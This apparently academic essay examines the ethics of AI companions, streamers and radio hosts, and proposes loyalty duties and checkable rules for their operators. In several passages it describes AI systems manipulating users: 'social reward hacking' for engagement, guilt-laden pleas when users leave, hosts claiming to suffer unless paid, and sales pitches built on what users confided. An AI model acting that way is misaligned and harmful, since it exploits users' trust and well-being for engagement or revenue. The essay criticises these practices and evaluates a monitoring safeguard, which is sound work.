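The manipulation argument assumes that people are entitled to make up their own minds. Influence respects this entitlement if it works through reasons the person would accept, and is manipulation if it works through something else, such as guilt. An operator therefore wrongs people if its host manipulates them for the operator's benefit.

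Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe how this can happen without a manipulative designer. In what they call "social reward hacking", an AI system uses social cues to shape what a person wants or believes, putting its short-term targets, such as longer conversations or better ratings, ahead of the person's long-term well-being. Their opening example is a blogger who fell in love with an AI without wanting to and felt "emotionally hijacked".

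Much harmless influence doesn't work through reasons either. A presenter's cheerful voice keeps people listening, and few of them would object if someone explained why. A better test is whether the influence would still work once people had it explained to them. Kirk and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask designers to help users notice patterns they "would not reflectively endorse". In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, opinions moved about half as far when people had read the bot's instructions, so about half of the persuasion failed this test.

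Kirk and colleagues recognise a gap in the test. A relationship with an AI can change a person's preferences, so someone who has loved a companion for a year may endorse whatever it does. An operator could partly avoid this problem by asking users, before any bond forms, whether they want the companion to try to delay them when they leave. I suspect few would say yes, and an operator that is reluctant to ask probably expects that answer too.

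"Socioaffective alignment" is the researchers' name for making a system serve a person's goals while allowing for the fact that the relationship changes those goals. It asks designers to deal with three conflicts within the user:

- **Present and future wishes.** A companion might sometimes encourage a user to do a difficult task themselves, even if they would rather have help.
- **Influence and independence.** It should persuade with sound arguments and evidence, and only if the user wants that kind of help.
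- **AI and human company.** It should offer comfort without drawing the user away from other people.

Kirk and colleagues also want researchers to study real users over time, and operators to build tools that flag harmful patterns early. These aims are sensible, but they leave open the hardest decision, which is whether a companion's influence is good for the user. A companion that encourages a shy user to go to a party may be helping him, or it may be nagging him when he prefers to stay in.

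### Hosts that seem to need care

Guilt is especially effective at bypassing people's judgement if they feel responsible for the host. De Freitas's 2026 paper on companions as attachment and caregiving targets explains why they might feel this way. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises the paper's four signs of attachment: people want to be close to the companion, turn to it for comfort, draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives, and feel distress at losing it. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

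A companion can also appear to need care, but its need, unlike a dog's or a baby's, is a line of text that the operator could remove. De Freitas doesn't treat attachment as harmful in itself, but distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that may develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update. This suggests that designers should keep a companion's behaviour steady and never have it make the user responsible for its feelings.

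A blanket ban on AI hosts that ask for care would prevent some harmless fun. Many of Neuro-sama's fans enjoy worrying about their "electronic daughter", just as children have long enjoyed dolls that cry. Asking for care becomes a problem when the care costs money or the user no longer feels free to stop.

### Trust and confidences

The loyalty argument comes from the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must put first the interests of those who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) observes that a lawyer, doctor or accountant may not use a client's secrets against the client, and that American free-speech law doesn't protect professionals who do. Balkin proposes similar duties for some online services. Whether a service qualifies depends on the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, not on the company's size.

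Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose that a company owes a person this duty under four conditions: the company invites trust, the person becomes vulnerable by exposing information or experiences, the company controls the person's data and what they see, and the person does trust it. The company may not then design its product or use data in ways that conflict with the person's interests, and it cannot avoid the duty by having the person click "I agree".

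A companion app easily meets all four conditions. A radio host such as Thy invites trust, but the listener reveals nothing to it and can change the station. An AI streamer falls in between. Most viewers reveal little more than their viewing habits, but a fan who pays to tell the host about a bereavement has confided in it, even if thousands of people are watching.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives a further reason to apply the duty to companions. A fiduciary has normally undertaken to act for somebody, and Lange argues that a developer can do this through design. A system built to express concern for a user's interests invites the user to rely on that concern, regardless of the terms of service. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) also argues that companies acquire these duties when they design a system to behave like a trusted advisor. For example,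 a system funded by payday lenders should disclose this when a user asks about loans.

Lange's most useful point is that disloyalty doesn't depend on harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the client could not rely on her judgement. This matters for companions because nobody has shown that their pleas or warmth cause lasting harm to the average user. The loyalty argument is therefore the strongest of the three for private conversation. It requires only evidence that users trusted the operator and that the operator put its own interests first, whereas the exploitation argument requires evidence of what a companion does to people over time.

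### Human hosts profit from attachment too

One objection is that radio presenters and streamers have always made their living from their audiences' affection. A presenter who chats about her children is partly building loyalty to the station, and we don't ask her to act as her listeners' trustee.

Defenders of stricter duties can point to an AI's scale, personalisation and constant availability, but these matter more in private conversation than in broadcasting. Scale is a poor reason to treat an AI broadcaster differently, because a human presenter can already reach millions. It is a much better reason in private conversation, because no human could keep up a thousand close friendships at once. Personalisation matters mainly in private too, since a companion can adapt to one person's fears while a broadcast host says the same thing to everyone. Radio has long been available through the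 night, but a human friend has to sleep, which limits how much anyone can rely on them.

The operator's ownership of the persona is the only difference between AI and human hosts that holds in every format. A human presenter can refuse to read a dishonest advertisement, and her reputation suffers if she agrees. An AI host has no such independence, so the operator has to make such ethical judgements itself. In broadcasting, this supports a duty for the operator to answer for everything the host says, including false claims about its life, but not a duty to look after each listener.

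The objection also assumes that human hosts may do as they like. A streamer who tells a lonely fan that a real friend would subscribe is behaving badly too. But he can do this to only a few fans at a time, and he has to face his own conscience afterwards.

Operators can also turn a public bond into a private one. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) describes CarynAI, a clone of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie that charged fans $1 a minute to talk to it as a "girlfriend". That is $60 an hour, or 2,000 times what Ark Invest estimates a companion app earns from subscriptions. This compares a list price with an average, but it suggests how much an existing attachment can be worth. If CADA had let listeners chat privately with Thy, the station should have taken on a companion operator's duties.

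### Adults who choose the bond

Some adults want an AI partner, know what it is and resent the suggestion that they need protection. Richards and Hartzog accept that their proposal is somewhat paternalistic. They prefer loyalty as serving a person's best interests to loyalty as obedience, because companies can so easily manufacture consent.

A duty to act in users' best interests goes too far if it lets the operator of a companion decide what sort of life is good for them. A woman may prefer an evening with her companion to one with her colleagues, and the operator shouldn't judge that choice for her. A ban on conflicts of interest is less intrusive because it restricts the operator's conduct and leaves her free to choose the relationship. Under such a ban, the operator couldn't train the companion to keep her talking until three in the morning, though she could still choose to stay up that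 late.

Consenting to a relationship doesn't mean consenting to everything the other party does with it. People who marry, for example, haven't agreed to let their spouse sell their diaries. Some users may not have chosen the bond at all. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that public debate and policy are wrongly based on the image of a lonely person who deliberately seeks comfort from a dedicated companion. When someone uses a general assistant for work and gradually starts confiding in it, it is hard to say when they agreed to become attached.

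Broadcast audiences need less of this protection, because the host can't respond to a listener's fondness by changing its approach.

### Shareholders and users

Khan and Pozen, the best-known critics of Balkin's proposal, argue in *Symposium* that a company such as Facebook can't be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for profits. Only advertisers pay the company, so it has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also fear that a fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from the business model and market power that cause much of the harm.

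Richards and Hartzog reply that the law constantly makes companies give up profits for other people's sake. A federal minimum wage costs shareholders money and overrides any state rule requiring directors to maximise returns. Partners in a law firm owe duties to one another, but their duties to clients come first. A statute could likewise put companies' duties to users ahead of their duties to shareholders.

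This answers the legal objection, but a practical one remains. A company that earns money from disloyalty will look for ways around the duty, so the rules have to cover how it earns that money. That is easier with a subscription companion than with Facebook, because the user is the paying customer. If a subscriber on a flat fee chats for an extra hour, the operator earns nothing more that month and uses more computing power. The operator mainly wants her to renew, and it can achieve this by making the companion good company or by making her afraid to leave. A loyalty rule would allow the first method and forbid the second.

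Advertising-funded companions are much harder to defend. Radio also depends on advertisers, but its listeners never expected the station to act on their behalf, and advertising rules already deal with most of the conflict of interest.

### A million viewers with different interests

An AI streamer can't know what is good for each of a million viewers. One may be watching instead of sleeping, while another may be recovering from an operation and glad of the company. Khan and Pozen similarly argue that Facebook, unlike a doctor or lawyer, doesn't exercise individual judgement for each customer.

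A company can obey a ban on conflicts of interest without knowing each user individually. The trustee of a large pension fund has never met most of its members, but she can avoid lending their money to her brother. Richards and Hartzog also limit the duty to what people have exposed to the company. In their example, a dating app should serve its users' interests in the relationships they hope to form, but it needn't remind them to brush their teeth.

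The objection does defeat any broad duty of care for a broadcast or stream, because the operator can't tailor the show to the viewer who should be asleep, and trying to would require intrusive monitoring. The operator can still avoid designs that would be unfair to almost anyone, such as a host that says it will suffer unless viewers pay. The objection doesn't apply to the operator of an AI companion, which holds a separate record of each user's conversations and can change the replies to one person without affecting anyone else.

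### Requirements that outsiders can check

A North Carolina bill would require chatbot platforms to serve the best interests of all their users, according to *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*. An inspector could hardly test whether a platform complied, but four narrower requirements would provide much of the same protection.

| Requirement | How to check it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
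| No reward for time spent | Inspect training targets, staff bonuses and records of experiments on users | Private conversation |
| No pleas at exit | Send test goodbyes and cancellations | Private conversation |
| No sales based on confidences | Compare the offers made to matched test accounts | Private conversation and paid messages to a streamer |
| Published measures of dependence | Repeat the survey with an independent sample | Companion apps and heavily used assistants |

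The first requirement addresses the cause of many other problems. Lange distinguishes signals that a user has benefited, which an operator may freely pursue, from measures of retention or revenue, which create a conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores fall between the two because people often like flattery. He proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the companion's behaviour, recording the reasons for each decision, and having outsiders review the training.

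Lange also holds that an operator must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and otherwise stop the conflicted activity. Applying that last step to a whole service would close many companions, so it is more reasonable to apply it to the training target. An operator may count hours of use to plan its servers, but it shouldn't train a companion to increase them. Radio stations have always kept the presenters who attract the most listeners, but the rule would make no sense for them because audience figures don't teach a presenter how to keep a particular person listening.

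The ban on pleas to stay is easy to justify, because these pleas kept people in chats they still wanted to leave. It should also cover pleas made when a user tries to cancel a subscription. The nearest equivalent in a livestream is a host that begs viewers to extend a paid countdown.

An auditor could test whether an operator uses what users confide to sell them things. The auditor would open 200 pairs of accounts and discuss the same everyday subjects from both accounts in each pair, but mention a recent breakup from only one. If the accounts that mentioned a breakup consistently received more offers or higher prices, the operator would need to explain the difference.

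*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model text for legislators that bans using chat logs to decide whether to show someone an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. In July 2026 Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal bill based on it, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped to write the model. The model defines an advertisement as something that a brand pays the chatbot's provider to show, so the ban doesn't seem to cover an app that promotes its own premium tier. A separate limit on using emotional profiles would stop the app from timing that offer for when a user feels lonely, but not from basing it on an ordinary remark about holidays. A ban on using what people confide to sell them things should also cover the operator's own products.

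The case for publishing measures of dependence rests on a duty of care. Lange argues that this duty includes finding out whether users are becoming dependent. An operator can see a pattern across thousands of users that no single user could notice, so it can't use ignorance as an excuse. Winters and colleagues would require providers to assess the risk of emotional dependence and publish information about it at least quarterly, using measures that the state's attorney general chooses.

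The proposed definition of dependence is too broad. It includes anyone who relies on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or who expresses distress at the thought of losing it. That would cover a housebound man whose chatbot hasn't replaced anyone in his life, and almost everyone who is fond of their chatbot. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of users whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they see less of other people than they would like. If the survey were voluntary and anonymous, the operator also wouldn't need to search all users' messages for signs of distress.

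Even good figures would need careful interpretation, because some apps attract lonelier people than others. Changes within the same app, particularly after a redesign, would be more informative than a ranking of apps.

### A second model that checks the conversation

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested a technical safeguard that works during the conversation. A second language model reads each new message and everything before it, then decides whether the user and chatbot have what the researchers call a parasocial relationship. It does this five times because its answers can vary. If enough of the answers are yes, the system can end the conversation or rephrase the chatbot's reply.

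The researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user but no such relationship formed, and the last ten contained neither. A version of Claude then checked the conversations.

| Yes answers needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering ones blocked | Others blocked |
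|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With the strictest standard of agreement, the checker made no mistakes and caught the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. But the test included only 30 conversations. Even if they were typical of real ones, a checker with this record could plausibly miss a quarter of parasocial conversations and wrongly block one in seven of the rest.

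The synthetic conversations probably weren't typical. One invented user began by saying the chatbot was now the only source they trusted, but real attachment is seldom so obvious in the first message. Claude also both wrote and judged the conversations, so the checker may have recognised its own style. The researchers acknowledge that they used synthetic conversations and a single family of models, and they did not test whether blocking or rephrasing helps anyone.

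The checker would also be hard to use on a companion app because it checks for any relationship, healthy or not. It might block a contented user who says good night to her companion. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, as an ordinary chatbot. An app that earns three cents an hour may not be able to afford that, although Rath and colleagues suggest that smaller models might be enough.

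A narrower checker would be more useful. It could read only the companion's draft reply and the few messages before it, and look for things the operator has promised to avoid, such as a plea to stay, a claim to be suffering or a sales pitch based on something the user said in confidence. It wouldn't have to judge the user's state of mind or keep a record of it. An AI streamer could use the same check before each line goes on air, if the delay didn't spoil its comic timing. A radio station whose host reads out three sentences an hour can have a person check them first.
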